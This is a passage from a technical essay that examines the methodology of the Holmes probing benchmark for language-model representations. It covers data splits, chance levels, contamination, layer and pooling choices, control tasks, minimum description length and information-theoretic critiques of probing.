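Template-made sentences also resemble each other across the train-test split. All 2,000 sentences of a BLiMP paradigm come from one template, so the probe trains and tests on the same kinds of frame. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's sentences for low structural diversity. A high test score shows that the probe works on new words in a familiar frame, but not whether it would work on the same contrast in a newspaper sentence. Talmor and colleagues split their age comparisons more strictly, training on ages 43 to 120 and testing on ages 15 to 38, so the model could not succeed by remembering particular numbers.

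Splitting pairs into single sentences raises another issue. Waldis and colleagues do not say whether the two halves of a pair stay together when they divide the data. If they shuffle the sentences individually, the halves land in different parts with probability

$$1 - (0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.46,$$

and about 280 of the 400 test sentences have their partner in the training data. Overlap of this kind normally inflates scores, but here it would more likely lower them. The partner has nearly the same words and the opposite label. A probe that has linked "glaciers" with "unacceptable", because it saw only the bad half of a pair, will tend to reject the good half in the test. The effect on a linear probe is probably small, and it should be similar for all encoders, so rankings would suffer less than absolute scores. Keeping pairs together would remove the doubt at no cost.

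### Chance levels differ between datasets

The conversions also determine how many instances carry each label, which affects how to interpret a score. The BLiMP and Zorro datasets are balanced by construction, but the oLMpics datasets are unbalanced if every answer option becomes a statement. A probe that learns nothing useful from the oLMpics datasets tends to predict their most common label, "incorrect".

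| Options per question | Incorrect statements | Accuracy of always answering "incorrect" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 0.44 |

The chance level is close to zero when a dataset has many labels. If the most common of 50 part-of-speech tags covers 15% of the words, a probe that always predicts that tag gets an F1 of 0.26 for it and 0 for the other 49, an average of 0.005. Waldis and colleagues report task scores of about 0.3 for datasets with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, and 0.6 to 0.9 for datasets with two. The 0.3 is therefore much further above chance than it looks, and a field average that mixes both kinds of dataset partly reflects how many labels they have.

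### Nonsense words and perturbed inputs

Bailly and Gábor (2020), in *Emergence of Syntax Needs Minimal Supervision*, argue that it is hard to build a natural dataset for grammar without clues from meaning. In "dogs bark", for instance, a model may get the agreement right because it has learned what typically barks. Their approach separates which words tend to occur together from the order in which they occur. A learner of pure grammar that has seen "cats eat rats" and "mathematicians prove theorems" should accept "wounds eat theorems" and reject "cats rats fear".

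Researchers have used the same idea to test probes. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes to recover dependency trees from ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences in which they had replaced the meaningful words with invented ones and kept the grammar intact. The cucumber sentence, for example, might become "And then, the plonder was smolted into the air." The probes did worse with every model tested. For one probe, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, and BERT's lead over simple baselines shrank by 53%. So a good part of the probes' apparent success at finding grammar came from familiar words, though in most cases the models still beat the baselines. Arps and colleagues (2024) swapped in real words that fit the grammar but not the meaning, in five languages. Scores fell again, but the probes kept most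 of their performance, and the paper concludes that they do pick up syntax. The two results are compatible because invented words are a harsher test. Encoders have rarely or never seen them in training, so some of the drop may reflect poor vectors for strange words.

La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, stayed closer to ordinary text. They replaced words with related ones from WordNet, a dictionary database, requiring every word in the sentence to keep its part of speech. They measured the worst drop that a fixed number of replacements could cause, averaged over four tasks: rebuilding the dependency tree, tagging parts of speech, finding the root of the tree and estimating its depth. On six English corpora, BERT's representations were as brittle as fixed word vectors. This result seriously challenges the view that a probing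 score is a stable property of an encoder. Still, the worst case is a severe standard, and keeping the parts of speech does not always keep the grammar. "Gave" and "donated" are both past-tense verbs, but "Ann donated him a book" is at best awkward.

Talmor and colleagues built two controls for their questions. One replaced key words such as "age" and "than" with nonsense, and the other deleted everything except the gap to be filled and the two ages. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed and trained only the small network that makes the prediction. The control figures below are the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, weighted toward small training sets.

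| Model, on age comparison | Accuracy with no training | Best accuracy after training | Loss with nonsense words | Loss with only the ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 98% | 100% | 31 | 51 |
| BERT, large, trained by masking whole words | 70% | 100% | 13 | 15 |
| BERT, large | 50% | 57% | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed GloVe vectors | 49% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa and the BERT version both reach 100% after training, but only RoBERTa falls to chance (50%) when the wording is removed. The BERT version loses much less, so it learned a good part of the task from the training examples. Even GloVe vectors, which don't come from a pre-trained language model, reach 79%. Holmes reuses the questions without these controls, so readers cannot tell from its age-comparison score whether a model already had the ability or learned it from the training examples.

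### Text the model has already seen

Many of the source datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Waldis and colleagues accept that pre-training data probably included some of the texts, and that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) probably included some of the tasks, such as finding names. They argue that a benchmark that uses representations remains valid because instruction tuning shapes the model's answers and does not explicitly align its representations.

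Their own results count against this. They compared 11 instruction-tuned models with the versions from before the tuning, using the mean winning rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins. The differences would be near zero if tuning left the representations unchanged, but they range from −13 to +41 points within single fields, and the average for morphology is +10. FLAN-UL2 gained the most. It was tuned on a collection of tasks that includes CoLA, a set of 10,000 sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Judging acceptability is almost the same task as a converted minimal pair, but this overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because FLAN-T5 had similar training and gained only 9 points in morphology. Still, the representations clearly change, so the reply fails for instruction-tuned models.

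Contamination is less of a problem for encoders. BERT is older than BLiMP, so it cannot have been trained on it. Pre-training on a text is also less of a problem than pre-training on its labels, and a treebank's tags rarely appear next to its sentences on the web. BLiMP is more exposed because its public files store each acceptable sentence beside its unacceptable partner, and the web pages and code used to train a recent encoder may include those files. Warstadt and colleagues published their generation scripts, so a tester can check for contamination by generating new pairs and comparing a probe's scores on the new and old pairs.

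## From sentence to vector: layer, pooling and width

A probe takes one list of numbers as input, but an encoder produces many. For the cucumber sentence, the smaller BERT computes 13 vectors in each of its 12 layers. Benchmark designers must pick a layer and a pooling rule, which turns several token vectors into one. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two encoders' scores.

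### How Holmes builds the probe's input

Waldis and colleagues take every vector from the last layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, they average those tokens' vectors to get one vector for the word. They average again over a span or a whole text, and for tasks about two spans or texts they join the two averages end to end.

| Input | What the probe receives | Length with the smaller BERT |
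|---|---|---|
| Text | average over the text | 768 |
| Text pair | the two averages, joined | 1,536 |
| Span | average over the span | 768 |
| Span pair | the two averages, joined | 1,536 |

Averaging has a simple consequence for a linear probe. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the token vectors of a text and $w$ the probe's weights for one label. Leaving out the constant, the label's score is

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w \cdot h_i,$$

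so the probe in effect scores every token separately and averages the results. If a single token carries the evidence, its contribution shrinks as the text gets longer. In "And then, the cucumber were hurled into the air." the vector of "were" makes up one eleventh of the average. An encoder can spread evidence of the error to the other ten vectors, which limits the loss. A decoder can't do this for the five tokens before "were", because it computes their vectors without the verb. The original edge probes learned a weight for each token in a span instead of weighting them equally. That helps a probe focus on the informative word, but it also gives the probe more to learn.

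### Three vectors for the same text

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, ran FlashHolmes on four encoders with three different vectors for each text. The first was the average of the text's token vectors. The second was the vector of the marker that these encoders put at the start of the input, which researchers often use to represent a whole sentence, especially after fine-tuning. The third was the vector of a random token.

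The "BERT" in the paper is multilingual BERT and the "RoBERTa" is XLM-RoBERTa, while DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA are English models. Waldis and colleagues tested the English versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the scores here for those two models are not comparable with those in Holmes. Part of the multilingual models' deficit below may come from having to cover many languages. Each cell gives the score with the average, then with the start marker.

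| Field | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.706 / 0.698 | 0.667 / 0.339 | 0.871 / 0.740 | 0.904 / 0.878 |
| Syntax | 0.752 / 0.705 | 0.723 / 0.435 | 0.795 / 0.622 | 0.819 / 0.774 |
| Semantics | 0.463 / 0.449 | 0.468 / 0.386 | 0.436 / 0.373 | 0.474 / 0.460 |
| Reasoning | 0.466 / 0.466 | 0.434 / 0.430 | 0.514 / 0.453 | 0.483 / 0.482 |
| Discourse | 0.347 / 0.361 | 0.356 / 0.353 | 0.345 / 0.336 | 0.353 / 0.361 |

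Averaging the token vectors gives the best scores in morphology, syntax and semantics for all four encoders. Using a random token's vector gives much lower scores in morphology (0.52 to 0.70) and in syntax (about 0.6 for multilingual BERT, DeBERTa and ELECTRA). The random token scores 0.37 to 0.41 in semantics, 0.45 to 0.49 in reasoning and 0.34 to 0.36 in discourse.

The choice of vector also changes which model scores higher. On syntax, DeBERTa beats multilingual BERT with the average but clearly loses with the start marker. Scores change more within single datasets. On the dataset that tests whether one sentence follows another, multilingual BERT gets 0.615 with the start marker and 0.429 with the average. A probe that always predicts the majority label also gets 0.429 if that label covers three quarters of the instances. BERT was pre-trained on this same task with the start marker as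 input, so a probe on the average misses something the model was trained to do.

### Vectors at right angles that score alike

Nastase and Merlo also measured how similar the three vectors are, using the cosine

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For ELECTRA, the average and the start marker are almost at right angles, yet their scores are close. For XLM-RoBERTa they point in nearly the same direction, and the start marker scores about half as much in morphology. The average and the random token are close in all four encoders and score very differently.

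Large components dominate the cosine, but a probe can put its weight on small ones. For example, the vectors (100, 0, 1) and (0, 100, 1) have a cosine of about 0.0001, but a probe that uses only the third component gives them the same output.

To check whether a sentence's start-marker vector and the average of its token vectors encode information in the same way, Nastase and Merlo built 4,004 artificial sentences with 14 patterns of noun, prepositional and verb phrases, each singular or plural. They trained a small neural network to pick, from eight candidates, the sentence with the same pattern as the input. A network trained on ELECTRA's averages scored 0.999 when tested on start markers, and one trained on start markers scored 0.971 on averages. So both vectors contain this information in much the same form, at least for these simple sentences.

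XLM-RoBERTa's start marker reached 0.789 on this test, but its FlashHolmes morphology score of 0.339 is barely above the 0.33 that a constant answer gets on balanced data. The information is at least partly there, but the linear probes did not recover it. They had much less training data, because FlashHolmes keeps only 1/32 of the training instances, or about 44 sentences for a BLiMP dataset, while the network had 2,576. DeBERTa shows the opposite result, scoring well on FlashHolmes but only 0.325 on the phrase patterns with its averages.

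### Are the reasoning and discourse scores at the baseline?

Scores on reasoning and discourse tasks hardly vary with the choice of sentence vector, and Nastase and Merlo infer that these scores are probably all close to the baseline. This is right for much of reasoning. On five of the oLMpics datasets, scores are 0.40 to 0.44 for nearly every encoder and vector, which is what a probe gets by always answering "incorrect".

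The reason is simpler for discourse. Ten of the 13 datasets give the same score with all three vectors, and most of these test spans, where the choice of sentence vector has no effect. Several score well above what a constant answer could reach. Coreference scores about 0.7, and sentence ordering scores 0.73 to 0.92. Results on the rhetorical-tree datasets are much weaker, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.13 for the distance between two spans. A discourse average near 0.35 therefore combines a few tasks that the probes do well with many that they can barely do.

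The same dilution affects semantics, where all 20 proto-role datasets are about spans. On each of four datasets, including the one on sentence length, all four encoders and all three vectors get exactly the same score. The probes almost certainly predict a single label for every input, so these datasets can't help compare the encoders.

### The claim that BERT's layers form a pipeline

The layer matters as well as the pooling rule. Older language software processed text in stages. It tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found names and semantic roles, and finally resolved coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, claimed that BERT's layers follow the same order. They ran the eight edge-probing tasks on the larger, 24-layer BERT and gave the probe a weighted sum of all layers,

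$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)},$$

where layer 0 is the token vectors before any context has entered them. The weights $s_\ell$ add up to 1, and the probe learns them, along with the scale $\gamma$, separately for each task. High weights suggest layers that are useful for the task.

They also trained a series of probes in which probe $\ell$ could use only layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain from adding a layer is $\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}_\ell - \text{Score}_{\ell-1}$, and the "expected layer" of a task is

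$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Across the layers, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. This order held on average, but not in every sentence. In one that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, then relabelled it as an organisation (the team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

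Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically tested this claim and a similar one by Jawahar and colleagues. Jawahar and colleagues had used Conneau's ten tasks and placed surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The rank correlation between that order and the best layer for each task is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the two surface tasks, it falls to 0.27. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9 of 12. The differences between layers can also be tiny, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for tense.

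Their more fundamental objection is that the expected layer can be high even when an early layer helps most, if many later layers each add a little. In Tenney's study, every task gained most from one of the first four layers, and six of the eight gained most from the first. Suppose layer 1 adds 0.10 to a score and each of the other 23 layers adds 0.005. The expected layer is then 7.4, although layer 1 helped 20 times as much as any other. A task may therefore appear late in the supposed pipeline only because its gains are spread out. The learned weights also give the pipeline little support, since their correlation with its order is 0.32 and not statistically significant.

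Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns separate weights over layers and token positions for each sentence. It placed the surface tasks in lower layers than the rest but did not separate syntactic tasks from semantic ones (rank correlation 0.13). The layer it weighted most heavily varied with the sentence and the random seed.

The rebuttal is right on its main point. Surface features are easiest to find in BERT's lower layers, but the evidence that syntax appears in earlier layers than semantics is weak.

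Probing studies often find that syntax is easiest to decode in the middle of a network. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that report where syntactic information is strongest, and middle layers were the most common answer. They add that these studies usually describe the encoding as stronger there but not limited to the middle layers, and that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently.

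### Why the last layer can understate a model

The last layer is the most common choice for probing large language models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) argues that its vectors should, in theory, contain the richest context because they have passed through every layer. That is plausible for a single token, whose vector can pick up more about its neighbours at each layer, but it does not hold for the sentence as a whole. Each layer is computed from the one below, so its vectors taken together cannot contain more information about the sentence than the previous layer's did. However, a linear probe can extract that information more easily from some layers than from others.

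Pre-training shapes the last layer for predicting words, and this affects decoders more than encoders. A decoder's last vector for "cucumber" has to help predict the next word, "was". A probe for the part of speech of "cucumber" is therefore using a vector trained to predict a different word. BERT is trained to predict the word at the same position, so its last vector for "cucumber" still represents "cucumber". Even so, Lequeu and colleagues found that position information fades in an encoder's last layer.

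Recent studies support this account. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested each layer's output on 32 MTEB embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often beat the last one, by up to 16%. Representations changed sharply in the middle of decoders and more mildly in encoders. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba among the models with this advantage and attributes it to final layers becoming too specialised for the pre-training task. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same advantage for all the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models it covers.

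In *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), linear probes recovered factual attributes well from both intermediate and last layers, so the last layer does not always lose much information. Most of this evidence also comes from embedding tasks and facts rather than grammar. The evidence makes it likely that Holmes underestimates decoders and that the choice of layer explains part of their deficit against encoders, but it does not show how much.

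Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer "only partially captures the complexity inherent in LMs across all their layers". They attribute their choice of this layer to the benchmark's scale and note that others can adapt their code to probe specific layers.

### Alternatives to the last layer

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | cheap, nothing to select | can understate a model, especially a decoder |
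| Best layer for each dataset | shows the model at its best | favours lucky runs and deeper models |
| Learned mix of layers | can combine information from several layers | does not show where the information is |
| Fixed relative depth | as cheap as the last layer | the best depth varies between models and phenomena |
| All layers reported | shows the whole curve | needs many more probes |

Picking the best layer is the easiest option to get wrong, because the highest score is partly luck. Waldis and colleagues found that scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If all 13 layers of the smaller BERT (counting layer 0) were equally good, the best of 13 single runs would still score about 0.03 above the true score. For Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, which has 80 layers, the difference would be about 0.05. Testers can avoid most of this inflation by choosing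 the layer on the development data and reporting its score on the test data.

A learned mix adds only 14 parameters to a probe for the smaller BERT, one weight per set of vectors and a scale. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), a comparison of a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, points out that the weights come from the training data alone and so do not show which layers matter for unseen text. In that study, the weights changed smoothly from one layer to the next even though the probe had no information about the layers' order, which suggests that the models add and remove information gradually.

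The 2026 study of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 proposes always using the layer at 60% of a model's depth, about layer 7 of 12 or layer 48 of 80. This is a sensible default for decoders, but it was tuned on embedding tasks.

Reporting every layer is the most informative option. One pass through the model produces all the layers, so only the probing takes more compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Waldis and colleagues needed about six GPU-days to encode the texts and two to probe one layer. Probing all 80 layers would take roughly 166 GPU-days on Holmes and about five on FlashHolmes. Encoders are far smaller, so there is little reason not to report every layer.

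### Wider vectors give the probe more to work with

Models also differ in the length of their vectors. If a benchmark uses the vectors unchanged, longer vectors give the probe more parameters. A linear probe with $K$ labels and $d$-dimensional vectors has $K(d+1)$ trainable parameters.

| Model | Vector length | Probe size with 50 tags |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, as used in Holmes | 300 | 15,050 |
| BERT, smaller version | 768 | 38,450 |
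| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 409,650 |

Each extra number in a sentence vector gives a linear probe another direction in which to separate the labels. In a plane, a straight line can split three points in any way, provided they are not all on one line, but some labellings of four points are impossible. In general, a linear probe on vectors of $d$ numbers can fit any two-way labelling of up to $d + 1$ points, unless the points are affinely dependent, as three points on a line are. With 44 training sentences and 768 numbers per sentence, a probe can fit the training data perfectly even if the labels are random.

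With plenty of training data, a wider vector usually raises probing scores because a linear boundary can separate more properties. With very little, it can lower test scores because the probe has more ways to fit accidents of the training sentences. The vectors compared by Lequeu and colleagues differ little in width, at 720 and 768 numbers, but a probe for a large decoder is ten times the size of one for a small encoder. A tester can make the probes equal in size by compressing all vectors to the same length first, for example by keeping the directions in which they vary most. This may lose information that only the wider model had.

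## Training the probe and testing whether its score can be trusted

Once the input vectors are fixed, Waldis and colleagues train the probe using the same procedure for every model and dataset.

| Setting | Value in Holmes |
|---|---|
| Probe | one linear layer from input to output |
| Length of training | 20 epochs (passes through the training data), keeping the epoch that does best on the development data |
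| Optimizer | AdamW, with batches of 64 instances |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, after a gradual increase over the first 10% of steps |
| Dropout | 0.2 |
| Repetitions | five, with different random seeds |

AdamW is a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and the learning rate scales all the steps. Dropout sets a random fifth of the input numbers to zero at each step, which discourages the probe from relying on just a few inputs. The seed controls the random parts of training, such as the probe's starting weights.

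A fixed recipe is easy to reproduce, but it gives some probes far more training than others. A BLiMP dataset has 1,400 training sentences, or 22 batches, so its probe takes 440 steps in 20 epochs. OntoNotes has about 2.07 million tagged training words, and a probe that uses all of them takes about 650,000 steps. With FlashHolmes's reduced training sets, a BLiMP probe takes 20 steps. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 20 steps can move it by about 0.01 at most. Some of the FlashHolmes probes that gave one answer to every input may have had too little training.

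### A probe that memorises words

A probe can also learn too much. If it can identify a word such as "cucumber" from its vector and memorize the tag that word had in training, it will tag most words correctly even if the encoder has no representation of nouns as a class, because most words rarely change tags.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "cucumber" might always be a past-tense verb and "the" always an adjective. The model cannot have learned these tags in pre-training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Its accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the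 accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 model that reads sentences in both directions with recurrent networks. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
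| Linear, forced through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units (an intermediate, non-linear step between the input and the answer) learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is by itself weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe did as well on the real tags and much worse on the random ones. Its 71% accuracy on the random tags is still a lot of memorisation for a probe that researchers chose for its simplicity.

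Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not improve the selectivity of the probe with 1,000 hidden units (4.5 without dropout, 4.1 with it), but it raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8. Holmes's combination of a linear probe and dropout is therefore sensible by this measure.

On harder tasks, a benchmark with only linear probes misses some of the information that a model encodes. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for word pairs got 89.0% right, compared with 92.3% for a probe with one hidden layer and 93.9% for a probe with two. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo encodes some information about sentence trees in a form that the simpler probe cannot use.

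Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, which helps a probe that looks up a tag for each word.

This explanation also reveals a weakness in the control task. To memorise a random tag, the probe has to recover the word from its vector, and how easily it can do so depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompting-based probe that reached 74.5% on the random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe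 is too strong or that the vectors identify words very clearly.

### What random labels test in Holmes

Holmes uses macro F1 in place of accuracy. With $y$ for the true labels, $y'$ for the random ones, and hats for the predictions of the two probes trained on them, selectivity is

$$S = F_1(y, \hat{y}) - F_1(y', \hat{y}').$$

Waldis and colleagues describe $y'$ only as randomly assigned labels and do not say whether a word keeps its label from one sentence to the next. If each instance gets its own random label, the two occurrences of "the" in the cucumber sentence may have different ones, and the probe can't memorise anything that would help on the test data. Its control score then ends up near the chance level however powerful it is, so selectivity is roughly the task score minus the chance level.

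The two designs are effectively the same for datasets of whole sentences, at least for the 88 from BLiMP and Zorro. Nearly every sentence occurs only once, so giving each sentence a fixed label is the same as giving each instance its own. Memorising a random label for "Craig explored that grocery store" doesn't help a probe predict the label of a different sentence in the test set.

Holmes's published figures fit this reading. Datasets with two labels have task scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 and selectivity of about 0.2 to 0.5, so their control scores must be around 0.4, between the scores for a constant answer and random guessing. Datasets with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, have task scores around 0.3 and selectivity of 0.1 to 0.4, so their control scores are at most about 0.2. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71% of its memorisable tags right. Accuracy and macro F1 aren't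 directly comparable, since macro F1 gives rare tags as much weight as common ones, but the gap suggests that Holmes also randomises word labels per instance.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how little such a control can vary. The study trained control probes on shuffled labels for three artificial tasks. On the task where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.500, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, and on the other two they were just as close to the baseline. Subtracting the control accuracy still makes scores such as 0.3 on 50 tags and 0.8 on two labels more comparable, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

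Control tasks are often defined more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, defines a control task as assigning random labels to the inputs and leaves out the central requirement of the original design, that each word always gets the same label.

A good control depends on which shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a recent example from outside linguistics, uses probes to sort internal states from a model's reasoning into successes and failures. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. In Holmes, the equivalent would be Hewitt and Liang's original control for single-word tasks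 and the comparison with GloVe for minimal pairs.

### Measuring the effort in bits

Holmes's other check, compression, comes from Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They note that accuracy doesn't reflect how difficult it was for the probe to learn the rule. A probe may need 50 examples with one representation and 50,000 with another, yet reach the same final accuracy.

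They measure the effort by treating the task as sending a message. The sender has the vectors and the labels, the receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The uniform code ignores the vectors and uses $\log_2 K$ bits for each of the $n$ labels, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 1 bit for 0.5. If the probe is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the label needs 6.6 bits.

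The receiver doesn't have a trained probe, though, and sending its weights would also take bits. The online code sends the labels in blocks to avoid sending the weights.

1. The sender transmits the first block, labels 1 to $t_1$, with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train the same probe on this block. They use the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes and no weights need to be sent.
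3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

Let $q_j$ be the probability that the probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct value of label $j$. The total cost is then

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}.$$

Compression is the cost of the uniform code divided by $L$:

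$$I = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}.$$

With two possible labels, the uniform code needs 1,400 bits for the 1,400 training sentences of a BLiMP dataset. Suppose the sender uses four blocks, and the probe learns faster from encoder A's vectors than from encoder B's.

| Labels | Probe trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits, A | Bits per label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 175 | nothing | 1.0 | 175 | 1.0 | 175 |
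| 176 to 350 | 175 labels | 0.8 | 140 | 1.0 | 175 |
| 351 to 700 | 350 labels | 0.5 | 175 | 0.9 | 315 |
| 701 to 1,400 | 700 labels | 0.3 | 210 | 0.3 | 210 |
| Total | | | 700 | | 875 |

The compression is 1,400 / 700 = 2 for A and 1,400 / 875 = 1.6 for B. The last probes are equally good, so an ordinary test after training might not distinguish the encoders, but the code length does because it adds up the probe's performance at every stage of learning.

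Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type that memorises easily. Layer 0, ELMo's input layer, represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Online code, real tags (thousand bits) | Online code, random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
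| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their code length was never shorter. Code length also varied less between random seeds. Accuracy was slightly higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one seed, and the order was reversed with another, but the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tried a second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

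The chance level for compression depends on the label frequencies. The uniform code treats all labels as equally likely, so a probe can compress them just by learning which labels are common. In an oLMpics dataset where 80% of the statements are incorrect, a code that uses only this fact needs 0.72 bits per label, which gives a compression of 1.39 with no information from the encoder. On a balanced BLiMP dataset, a code based on label frequencies gives a compression of exactly 1. To separate the effect of label frequencies from the encoder's contribution, a tester can divide the length of the frequency-based code by $L$, instead of the length of the uniform code.

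### The argument for the strongest probe

Both checks are based on the assumption that a probe which learns a lot by itself is a problem. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead that testers should always use the best probe available.

They define the goal of probing as estimating how much information the representation $R$ holds about the label $T$. In information theory this is the mutual information

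$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and uses it perfectly. Nobody can compute the second term directly. A probe's average cost per label, $-\log_2 p$, is always at least as large, so $H(T)$ minus that cost is a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a higher and therefore more accurate bound, so there is no reason to handicap it.

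The next step is more awkward for anyone who builds a probing benchmark. Processing data can't add information about anything, so an encoder's vectors hold no more information about a label than the sentence $S$ does. They also hold no less, provided that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, since someone could then in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. Write $f$ for the encoder:

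$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and so do the vectors of any other encoder that gives different sentences different vectors, including one with random weights. A perfect probe would score the same on all of these encoders, and its score would measure how predictable the labels are from English sentences.

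The mathematics is sound, and the assumption about distinct vectors is mild. The result shows that the total amount of information is the wrong quantity for comparing encoders. Pimentel and colleagues accept that how easy the information is to extract is a separate quantity. They recommend that researchers define it properly, and mention work by Xu and colleagues from 2020 as a possible first attempt. That work introduced usable information, which replaces the perfect probe with the best probe from a fixed class, such as all linear probes. It measures how many bits the representation saves compared with the best guess a probe from that class can make without it.

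Processing can increase usable information without adding new information. On BLiMP's agreement datasets, for example, a linear probe fails on averaged fixed word vectors but can find the answer once an encoder has combined the two words that must agree. Holmes's task scores are reasonable rough measures of usable information, and compression also reflects how many examples the probe needs.

The reply makes the class of probes part of the definition of "usable". Taking "usable" to mean "usable by a linear probe on the average of the last layer's vectors" is a convention, and a benchmark's results are relative to that choice. Later layers of a network are not linear, so the model may easily use information that the probe cannot.

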